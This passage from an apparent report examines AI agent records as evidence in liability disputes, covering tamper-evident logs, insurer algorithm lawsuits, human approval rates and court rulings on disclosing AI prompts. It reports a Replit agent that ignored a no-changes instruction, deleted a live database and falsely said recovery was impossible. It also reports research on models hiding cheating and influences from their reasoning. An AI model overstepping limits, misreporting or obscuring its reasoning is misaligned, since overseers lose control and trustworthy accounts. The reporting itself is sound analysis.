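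A civil court also applies a lower standard of proof than these verdicts require. A claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not, and a judge might well find that the agent sent the fourth email if nobody else at the firm had used the account that day. Zhao says a verdict on a policy does not decide liability. No one has tested the method on real logs. Zhao suggests testing it by planting violations, deleting records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

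The florist's accountant is better able than this firm to support one kind of claim. If he says he reviewed every return before the agent filed it, an auditor could take the complete list of filings from the IRS acknowledgements, which he didn't write, and look for a dated review note for each return.

### Agent Flight Recorder and public ledgers

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured the overhead of a more elaborate tamper-evident log. Each entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the versions of the software, and any delegation from another agent.

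The recorder chains the entries and groups them into batches of 100. It combines the fingerprints in each batch in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one remains, called the root. This structure is a Merkle tree. The recorder links each root to the previous one and publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Checking one entry requires only that entry and about seven other fingerprints. The recorder can also encrypt each entry with a separate key, so the accountant could show the florist's entries to her lawyer without revealing other clients' entries.

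The added time and storage are small. With everything switched on, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and sign the transaction. Based on measured usage and assumed fees, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and about $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Most of the events were synthetic, but five short runs of a real coding agent showed a similar pattern.

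Bindschaedler and colleagues then attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the last entry, which has no later entry to reveal a change, but the batches exposed them. The keeper can also fork a log, creating two versions that share a beginning and are each valid alone, perhaps one for the florist and one for an insurer. Only the published roots exposed these forks.

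The tests don't show that the blockchain adds anything to a checkpoint that some other outsider holds. The fork failed because its roots didn't match roots that the keeper could no longer change, and a copy with a timestamping company or the florist's lawyer would have exposed it just as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they did not compare their system with signed or timestamped logs. Their argument for the blockchain is that two organisations in a dispute may never have agreed on a neutral record keeper, and with a public ledger they don't have to.

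That advantage is probably small in most professional disputes. A court can hear evidence about a timestamp from a company that neither side chose in advance, and parties who already have a contract can name a checkpoint holder in it. The ledger also still requires some trust. The operator has to announce which blockchain identity is its own, and someone has to keep the entries, since a fingerprint of a lost log proves only that the log existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. Firms whose agents deal with strangers, with no contract and perhaps no common court, have more reason to pay the $2.30.

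In any case, a ledger can't show what the recorder never received. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal.

### Cost, collusion and unseen actions

Keeping independent records adds little computing overhead. Dai and colleagues' proxy added about a millisecond to each call. Their ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but the way they stored it took up 2.78 times as much. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and keeping a tamper-evident record of it. These figures exclude the staff time needed to compare the records and follow up mismatches, which is likely to be the main expense for a three-person accounting practice. A second record can also mean a second copy of clients' data, which Zhao addresses by keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs.

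Collusion is harder to rule out. In the email case, the three writers belong to one firm, where the identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the delivery log. This separation may satisfy an internal auditor checking on the team that runs the agent. A client suing the firm has less reason to treat the writers as independent, because the defendant controls all three.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The operator can't forge a receipt without the service's key, but a service could still collude with the operator and sign a false one. Figuera replies that a real transaction often involves several services, so a false receipt would tend to lack matching receipts from the others, but calls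 this an extra layer of defence, not a guarantee. The larger problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

The model provider's copies of the calls are another possible check on the operator. For the 84 later runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. When they repeated this with two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. Unlike the IRS, the provider is also not a neutral witness if the accountant plans to blame it for the florist's loss.

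Some actions leave no record on a second system. An agent that never contacts a participating service produces no receipts, and Figuera points out that its owner can't tell it from an agent that did nothing. The main response is to block routes that avoid the second system. In the 84 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy, and no connection bypassed it. This is practical in a laboratory or for a firm that sends all its mail through one gateway, but much less so for an accountant whose agent runs on his laptop with his own passwords.

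Some steps have no outside effect. When the florist's agent counted the loan as sales, the IRS received only a return with a total on it, and its acknowledgement doesn't show where the total came from. An independent record of what the agent read could only have been made between the harness and the model. If the accountant didn't put a proxy there, the only other copy is probably the model provider's.

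## Human approvals and the agent's own explanations as evidence

The accountant has no proxy log, but he can probably show that he clicked "approve" before the return went to the IRS. He may also have a message in which the agent gives reasons for counting the loan as sales. People tend to rely on these two records to show who decided, but either can look complete without establishing that.

Much of the best evidence about sign-offs comes from lawsuits against two American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth. Patients allege that both companies promised medical staff would decide claims but let software decide them instead. The software is simpler than an AI agent, but the dispute over what a signature proves is the same.

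### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the system in 2023. According to former employees, the software flagged mismatches and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. Cigna sent one patient, Nick van Terheyden, a letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test because it was not "medically necessary". The Cigna doctor who signed the letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to internal records.

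Over two months, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, and according to the documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined. At the average speed, the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter would have needed about 40 hours for the 121,000 claims she denied.

A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or 0.2 seconds per claim, so the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. Even at 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 would take a minute, and nobody would have had time to open a file. The article doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time. The case counts come from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx", which former doctors said represented total denials.

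Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It also denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the 1.2-second figure, and it offered no other figure.

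That lawsuit began in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of it continue. According to Courthouse News, he found that counting a decision as the doctor's merely because "a medical director pushes the button" would conflict with the plain language of the plan. He was ruling on whether the patients had a case to argue, so he assumed their account of PxDx was true and made no finding about how Cigna's doctors really worked.

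Three of the six patients lost their PxDx claims in the same ruling because of a missing record. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) relied on a Cigna medical officer's sworn statement that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of it, so the court found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. An auditor using Zhao's rules would probably have called the question undecidable, since only Cigna vouched that its set of letters was complete, but a court has to decide on the evidence the parties bring.

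The parties also disagree about a letter to Randall Rentsch, one of the remaining patients. He says he received a denial letter indicating a PxDx review, while Cigna denies sending him a letter around the date he gives.

By late August 2026, only Rentsch and one other named patient remained in the case. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. The parties proposed that the patients ask in October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. At that point, the 1.2-second figure still rested on a press report of internal documents, and no court in the case had ruled on whether it was accurate.

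### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

The UnitedHealth case is about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients' surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, but the patients say that nH Predict made them.

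UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes who approves and refuses patients' stays at the company's subsidiary naviHealth. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve a stay but can't refuse one. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who make every refusal and do so without relying on the nH Predict tool. But the coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay. So even if the company's account is accurate, nH Predict can influence when a case comes up for possible refusal, and a doctor's signature on the refusal wouldn't show that influence.

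UnitedHealth said it had already produced over 5,500 documents and objected to producing many more. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the patients much of what they wanted:

| Subject | UnitedHealth had to produce | It could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions; the developers' names | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
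| Policies and training | Nursing-facility policies and training since 2017; the names of those who trained staff to use the tool | Policies for facilities where it doesn't use the tool |
| Incentives | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary documents for coordinators and doctors who make care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on the tool, and its members' names | Internal investigations of other AI tools |
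| Money | Savings that the company expected on this type of care when it bought naviHealth | General figures for value, revenue and profit |
| Individual decisions | Names and contact details of the doctors and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | The same details for everyone else, who number in the thousands |

Most of this material would never appear in a software log. It concerns the conditions in which people used the tool, such as what their trainers told them and whether their bonuses depended on speed. The names matter because a lawyer can question a coordinator under oath about what she normally did when the tool predicted a 14-day stay. If the florist's accountant employed a junior to check returns, the florist's lawyer could likewise ask for the junior's instructions, targets and daily workload.

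The court also rejected UnitedHealth's argument that documents from before July 2019, when it started using the tool, were irrelevant. Older records provide a baseline. The court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show which of the two was responsible, because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time and stricter human reviewers could have produced the same figures.

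The order decides only what the patients may see. Judge Shannon Elkins expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In August 2026, the parties were still preparing to argue over a class action. They were also disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence more than a year after the deadline, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

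### Time, materials and rejection rates

Suppose the florist's 18-page return appeared on the accountant's screen at 4:10:00 and he approved it at 4:10:09. He can't have read it in those nine seconds. Timing data can usually prove only an upper limit on the attention a person gave to a document during a particular period. He may have read a printed copy that morning and clicked through a batch of approvals in the afternoon. If so, he should be able to produce the copy, a note or an earlier log entry showing that he opened the file.

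A long interval between opening and approval is weaker evidence than a short one, because forty minutes could mean a careful check or a lunch break. Many logs record only the time of approval. The gap since the previous approval then gives a rough upper limit on the review time, provided that one person was reviewing one item at a time. An average can hide how long the disputed item took. If the accountant spent an hour on each of ten difficult returns and nine seconds on each of ninety others, his average would be about six minutes, though no return took close to that.

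The information a reviewer could see often matters more than how long he looked at it. If Cigna's doctors didn't have the patient file, they couldn't have worked out whether van Terheyden needed his test by spending another ten minutes on the same screen. An outside doctor who did have his medical record found that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid. In the florist's case, an approval screen that showed only her name, the tax due and a button would be much weaker evidence of review than one that showed each large deposit next to its source. To prove which screen he saw, the accountant would need the screen's contents or the version of the software that produced it. A grant tied to the exact return can prove that he approved that return and no other, but not that he understood it.

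A written reason under the signature doesn't prove that the signer reviewed the work either. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, described a different kind of review, in which nurses prepared the case and drafted the refusal. In an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, she said that some colleagues just pasted in the nurse's text and moved on. An agent can also draft a reviewer's note, so identical notes on forty returns would be a reason to ask who wrote them.

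Rejection rates can reveal a reviewer who never says no, but only if someone has an idea of how often he should have. Suppose the accountant approved 400 returns in a row, and another firm's check of a sample suggests that 5% contained an error that a competent reviewer could notice. About 20 of the 400 would then have had one. If the accountant caught half of such errors, the chance that he would reject none of the 400 is

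(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 25,000, if the errors are independent of one another. He was almost certainly not catching half. But if only one return in 1,000 had an error, a perfect reviewer would approve all 400 about two-thirds of the time. And even a proven habit of careless approval doesn't establish that he was careless with the florist's return, although a judge may find it persuasive.

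Appeals are a poor substitute for this kind of check because patients who appeal are not a random sample. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. In a letter to Cigna described by ProPublica, a congressional committee chair cited a reversal rate of about 80% for certain other denials. She wrote only that PxDx would be a concern if those figures were typical of Cigna's commercial plans.

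### How often people approve what an agent asks

Agents that write code often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but plans also give users more to disagree with, and most commands are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness.

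Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which request was dangerous. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

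An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to justify making that checker the default, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Accountants reviewing a client's return may be more careful. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% gives a lawyer a good reason to ask how many approvals the accountant had already given that day.

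Many users also give permission in advance. About half of command-line Claude Code users have written a rule that lets certain commands run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A log may then record an action as allowed even though nobody reviewed it.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, including its Team plan, have used the automated checker by default. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. When the checker lets an action through, no person has accepted it, so the entry is not the kind of approval that matters to the florist. A three-person firm that kept the default settings could have a complete log of permitted actions that records no human decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves,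 and a claimant's lawyer would probably quote that advice.

### The Replit agent's account of a deleted database

An agent's own explanation of a step can be unreliable, even when no person reviewed the step and the explanation seems like the next best record. In one incident in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a Replit coding agent and posting about it online. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives.

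Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and published its replies. They mixed accurate statements with a false one and one that nobody can check:

| Statement in the agent's messages | Evidence that tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live data | The empty database, and public confirmation by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad | True |
| It had ignored an instruction to change nothing | Lemkin's earlier messages | True |
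| A rollback could not restore the data | Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked | False |
| It had "panicked" | None | Unknown |

If Lemkin had believed the false statement and paid someone to rebuild the database, Replit could have argued that he caused that cost by not trying the restore function. Restoring the backup brought the data back, which showed that the statement was false.

The agent's confession was accurate on the main point, but Lemkin didn't need it to prove the deletion. The agent's explanation of its motive is much less useful. When a model answers a question about an earlier action, it normally produces a plausible continuation of the conversation, including the user's complaint. It has no separate record of the computation that led to the command. A person might write "panicked" after a mistake like this, and that probably explains the word better than anything that happened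 inside the model.

The instruction to change nothing was also only text in a chat, so it didn't remove the agent's access to the live database. Masad responded by announcing that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. In a dispute over fault, a record of the agent's access rights at the time would be more useful evidence than its apology.

### Whether written reasoning shows why an agent acted

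Many models write out reasoning before they answer or request a tool call. This text has a clear advantage over the Replit agent's apology because the model wrote it before acting and without an angry customer asking for an explanation. If the florist's trace contains the line "deposit is labelled sales, so include in gross receipts", that would suggest the label caused the error, but would not prove it.

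An agent's written explanation may leave out what influenced its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, its written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. The tax agent might likewise have followed last year's return, or a standing instruction to treat deposits as sales, and then written only about the label.

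Training can make a model's written reasoning a less accurate record of why it acted. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave out the plans but kept cheating. Google described a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less often, but it took more of them without mentioning them. Anyone reading only the reasoning could have concluded that the model's behaviour had improved. Reasoning that mentions nothing improper is therefore weak evidence that nothing improper influenced an action, especially if nobody outside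 the provider knows how it trained the model.

Rerunning the agent can test the explanation more directly. An expert could give the same version of the agent the same ledger 20 times with the "sales" label and 20 times without it. If the agent counted the loan as income in 19 runs with the label and 2 without it, the label very probably mattered. But the expert would need the original inputs and settings, and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time anyone sues. The result would also show only how the agent tends to behave, so some doubt would remain about the single run that produced the florist's return.

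### Reasons to keep the reasoning text

Written reasoning can still be very useful, mainly as evidence of what information the agent received. Suppose the accountant claims that the loan agreement was never in the folder, but the reasoning text includes the brother's name, the date of the loan and the repayment terms. If those details appeared only in the agreement, the agent almost certainly received it or a copy of its contents. This holds even if the text is wrong about why the agent counted the money as sales.

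Reasoning that never mentions the agreement is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't have it, since a model can receive a document and write nothing about it.

The text can also contradict a later account of supervision. A line such as "no reply from the accountant, proceeding to file" would be evidence against an accountant's claim that he approved the return first. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the agent might have missed his reply, but an investigator could then compare the time of the filing with the times of his messages. In the Replit case, someone could also test the claim that the data was permanently lost by attempting a restore.

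Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers log an agent's reasoning. A firm that does so should expect the reasoning to contain confidential client details and remarks that look bad out of context, and the other side may be able to obtain it in discovery. Some providers supply only a summary, which the firm should label as such because the original may have contained details that the summary omits. The reasoning is most useful when the firm also keeps the inputs and tool calls from the same run. With those, the florist's expert could check whether "labelled sales" accurately described the ledger or was made up.

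## A court orders an expert to disclose the prompts behind her report

If the florist's expert reruns the agent 40 times, the accountant's lawyer will probably ask for the prompts and all 40 results, including those that hurt the florist's case. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*, a federal court in Connecticut has ordered a party to disclose prompts after an expert's assistant used an AI model to find documents for the expert to read.

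### How GPT-4o narrowed the documents

The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued in 2021 over a petroleum storage terminal on New Haven's waterfront. It alleges that the terminal's operators, one of which trades as Shell Oil Products US, failed to prepare the terminal for severe storms and rising seas. The operators dispute this. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to give evidence about what Shell knew of these risks. She based her evidence partly on documents the operators had handed over in discovery.

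Oreskes and her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, discussed what to look for, and Kaurov ran the searches. He used OpenAI's GPT-4o on a Microsoft cloud server reserved for the case, and the model returned lists of document numbers. In *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, Twigger (2026) quotes Oreskes's testimony that she used AI "as a sieve". She also testified that she had read every document the model found and that AI had generated nothing in her report.

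CLF's account of which records survived became more definite over time, according to Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026). In August 2025, CLF said that nobody had stored any "experimental prompts". In December, Kaurov declared that he had not preserved a complete log of prompts and outputs. By June 2026, CLF was saying that no log existed in any form. These statements could all be true, but the first doesn't rule out a stored final prompt, and the second doesn't rule out a partial log.

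### Prompts as part of the expert's method

On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any AI prompts or queries that Oreskes "or her team" had used to produce the report. (Magistrate judges handle disputes before trial, and a district judge can review their orders.) eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable* (2026) quotes his main reason: "An expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery." Oreskes's method included how her team narrowed the operators' documents to a working set.

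An invented example shows why the cut matters. Say the operators produced 10,000 documents, the model listed 400, and Oreskes found 300 of those relevant. Her careful reading removes the 100 that the model should not have listed. It can't tell her anything about the 9,600 that she never saw. If the operators check a random 300 of those and find 3 relevant ones, that suggests a miss rate of 1%, or about 96 documents. The search would then have found

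300 ÷ (300 + 96) ≈ 76%

of the relevant material. A sample this small is imprecise, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 280. The missing documents might also differ from the ones she read. A prompt asking for warnings about sea-level rise could easily pass over a memo that called the risk small.

CLF argued that Oreskes had used "search terms", which it had already disclosed, and not prompts. But a search term is only one part of the instruction given to GPT-4o, as Minerva26 points out. GPT-4o responds to the whole instruction, and it may list a document about "storm surge" that never mentions "sea level", or leave out one that does. CLF's distinction would make sense for an ordinary keyword search, which finds every document containing the chosen words. Kaurov had also used the prompts interactively, so the results of one search could affect the wording of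 the next.

Farrish rejected two more of CLF's arguments. CLF said prompts were notes, and the parties had agreed in 2024 not to seek each other's expert "notes, drafts, or communications". Farrish replied that an agreement must be "quite clear" before it blocks relevant discovery, and this one did not mention AI. CLF also said it had nothing left to produce. Courts usually accept such a statement, but Kaurov's own declaration had referred to prompts, which gave the operators a reason to doubt it.

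The judge ordered CLF to search diligently for the prompts and, if it found none, to say so in a signed response. If that response later proved untrue, the operators could ask for sanctions. The judge made no finding that any prompts had survived.

### Prompts as part of "the basis" for an opinion

CLF objected, and the district judge, Vernon Oliver, suspended the order in June while he reviewed it. He upheld it in full in November and gave CLF until December 18, 2026 to comply. The ruling most likely dates from November 20, the date given in both Twigger's chronology and *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (Donovan, 2026), although the heading of Twigger's article lists signatures on November 6 and 11.

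Oliver added an independent ground for disclosure. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to state every opinion the expert will give and "the basis and reasons" for it. According to Twigger, Oliver held that prompts used to decide which documents an expert reviews are part of that basis.

This goes further than the ruling on methodology, because an expert's report must state its basis without a request, whereas a party normally has to ask for material in discovery. CLF had objected that the operators asked for the prompts only by email and never served a formal request. In June, Minerva26 considered this the objection most likely to succeed. The objection matters much less if the report should have included the information from the start.

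It also explains why CLF could not rely on Oreskes having delegated the search. The duty to disclose covers what supports the opinion, regardless of who typed the instructions. Kaurov and the model determined which documents Oreskes saw, so their work was part of the basis for her conclusions. If delegated work were exempt, an expert could keep any doubtful step out of the report by giving it to an assistant.

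The ruling comes from one trial court, and other courts need not follow it. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) called the precedent for the May order "thin", since CLF had argued that the one earlier case on methodology did not involve an expert. Mayer Brown also warned of broad demands for drafts and chat logs that nobody would ordinarily keep. The concern about cost is fair, but an expert who plans to testify can record a search as it runs, which costs far less than arguing about it for more than a year.

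The ruling also does not open every AI-assisted search to inspection. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn used AI to select which documents to hand over. The claimants wanted extra measurements of how well the software worked, including estimates of what it had missed. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the judge refused because they had not shown a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. The contrast with Oreskes is reasonable because LinkedIn was answering a request for documents, whereas an expert asks a court to trust conclusions that depend on her selection.

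### What to disclose when the record is incomplete

CLF's deadline had not yet passed in early December 2026. If CLF finds no prompts, answering "none" would satisfy the May order's requirement for a signed response but would do little to show that the selection was sound. CLF could also disclose the search terms, the model and its settings, the document set, and any surviving lists of results. If Kaurov wrote a program to send documents to the model, the program's code may contain the fixed part of each instruction. Minerva26 argues that CLF must also ask Microsoft whether Microsoft kept copies.

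Kaurov could rerun the search with prompts written from memory and compare the new lists with the old ones. A close match would be some evidence that the original search was sound. But models can give different answers to the same prompt, and he might remember his successful wording more clearly than the attempts he abandoned. CLF would have to label the result as a reconstruction.

Minerva26 recommends keeping complete instructions, refinements and outputs. To let another expert test the selection, the record would need five things:

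| Record | Contents | What the other side could test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction, including abandoned ones, with its author and time | Whether the wording favoured one side |
| Model | The exact version and settings | Whether a similar search gives similar results |
| Document set | Every document number, with a hash of each file | Whether some documents never reached the model |
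| Results | Every list that the model returned | What each change of wording added or removed |
| Human selections | What the expert read, used and set aside | Where her own judgement affected the evidence |

The table assumes that a person writes the prompts. An agent asked to "find everything on sea-level rise" may write dozens of queries, each based on the previous result. The expert's instruction would then explain very little about the search, and the queries would be in the agent's tool calls. The May order covers queries "used by" the expert's team, which arguably includes those written by an agent working for it.

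### When the other side cannot see the records

The Connecticut ruling doesn't apply to everyone who consults an AI system about a lawsuit, because two protections can keep records of those consultations from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares because of an actual or expected lawsuit. A court can order disclosure of work product if the opponent has a substantial need for it and no practical substitute, but it must guard against revealing a lawyer's opinions and strategy. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so the florist couldn't withhold her ledger just because she had sent her lawyer a copy.

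Three rulings have applied these rules to people who used AI in their own cases:

| Case | Who used the AI, and why | The AI service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner* | A criminal defendant with a lawyer, thinking through his case without the lawyer's direction | A public platform | No privilege and no work-product protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | A litigant without a lawyer, preparing the case | A tool that the court did not treat as an adversary | Work-product protection |
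| *Morgan v. V2X* | An employee without a lawyer, preparing a discrimination case | Allowed for confidential files only under strict contract terms | Protection for his thinking, but not for the name of the tool |

Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery* (2026) concludes that the courts are applying their usual tests to a new kind of record. The law firm writes that any one of several facts in *Heppner*, including the lack of involvement by counsel, would have defeated protection. None of those obstacles was present in *Warner*. A litigant without a lawyer does a lawyer's work, so that litigant's prompts can reveal strategy much as a lawyer's notes would.

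A client who has a lawyer could still argue that *Heppner* should not apply to a civil case. The civil rule protects material prepared "by or for" a party, and notes that a client prepares alone fit those words. Relying on that argument would be risky until more courts decide the point.

The service's terms also matter more for privilege than for work product, because sharing a communication with an outsider can destroy privilege, while work-product protection usually survives unless the material goes to an opponent or becomes much easier for one to obtain. In *Morgan*, the judge observed that routing information through another company's system, such as Gmail, does not give up all privacy. She was stricter about the other side's confidential files. Her order, quoted in Smith's *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (2026), bars anyone from putting such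 files into an AI system unless the provider's contract forbids training on them and restricts their disclosure to others. The employee had to name his tool because the company needed to know where its files were going, and he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy.

Later rulings have also separated facts about AI use from the thinking behind a case. In a copyright lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney, a judge ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to produce some data about their own use of AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that the judge found the broader requests irrelevant or shielded as work product. One of the few decisions about an agent concerns confidentiality instead. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a judge in *Airbnb v. Tillman* ruled that giving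 an agent access to a folder of confidential files counted as submitting them to AI.

### What this means for the florist's accountant

The trace of the original tax return would almost certainly have neither protection. The agent made it while doing ordinary work, months before anyone expected a lawsuit, and nobody was seeking legal advice. The same is true of the accountant's approval and the agent's written reasoning.

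If the accountant asks a public chatbot, after the florist's angry letter arrives, how to explain that he never compared her return with the ledger, *Heppner* suggests that the florist's lawyer may be able to read the question. If his own lawyer puts the same question to a system with confidential terms, attorney-client privilege and work-product protection are much more likely to apply. An expert who will testify for him should expect to disclose how she used AI to reach her opinion.

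When a client sues her law firm, the firm generally can't use attorney-client privilege to hide from her how an agent handled her case, because the privilege belongs to her. It may still protect the firm's agent logs from outsiders, but the client is the person most likely to bring a malpractice claim.

### A detailed trail can help either side

A full record can prove that a professional was careful, but it also lets an opponent see every clumsy question and abandoned theory. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes an expert for the manufacturer 3M who used ChatGPT to help write his report in a case about an explosion that killed three people. The title comes from his prompts. According to Bits of Blocks, the jury awarded more than $61 million and assigned 30% of the liability to 3M. Nobody can tell how much the prompts affected that figure, but they would have made it hard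 to present the expert as impartial.

An expert who searched fairly would lose her best evidence of it by keeping no prompts. CLF's experience shows that an opponent may also go on asking for records that do not exist, and deleting prompts once a lawsuit is likely can lead to sanctions. Keeping none would probably be safer for an expert who asks for a conclusion first and the reasons afterwards, at least until a duty to preserve the prompts applies.

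It is better to keep the factual record complete and legal strategy separate. The accountant's agent needs to record the ledger it received, the return it filed and any approval, but not his lawyer's assessment of whether the florist would win. If the lawyer later uses AI to analyse the trace, that should happen in a separate workspace under the lawyer's direction. Mixing legal analysis with the factual record makes it harder to disclose one without the other.

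*Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes an order in a copyright case about prompts that lawyers had written to test an AI system. Prompts that stayed with the lawyers remained protected, but the party had to produce those it had given to investigators or client witnesses to use. Searches that a lawyer drafts for a testifying expert could lose protection in the same way.

Federal rules give more protection to experts who advise a party but will not testify, so a legal team could have one of them explore the documents and have a testifying expert prepare the evidence. This works best if the testifying expert starts from the full set of documents. If she reads only the documents found with the adviser's prompts, the operators' argument about Oreskes would apply to her too.

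The rule on expert reports also lets the parties agree in advance on different disclosure terms. Minerva26 advises naming "AI prompts", "AI queries" and "AI outputs" in any agreement meant to cover them. Such an agreement binds both sides, so a party that wants to question the other expert's search may prefer full disclosure. If records contain trade secrets or other clients' data, a court can limit who sees them or how much a party must produce, as one did when it let UnitedHealth withhold its source code. A court can also order that producing a privileged passage does not waive the privilege, which reduces the risk of producing a long trace that nobody has time to check line by line.

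## Logs held by the AI provider: preservation, deletion and zero retention

If the accountant's software kept no record of the florist's return, the only record may be on the provider's servers. Whether it still exists depends on the provider's deletion schedule, and sometimes on a lawsuit that involves neither the accountant nor the florist. In 2025, a court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had asked it to delete.

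### The order to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's past answers because an answer that repeats an article would support their claim. *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, records the publishers' allegation that OpenAI had deleted a significant portion of the output logs from three ChatGPT plans since the day the Times sued.

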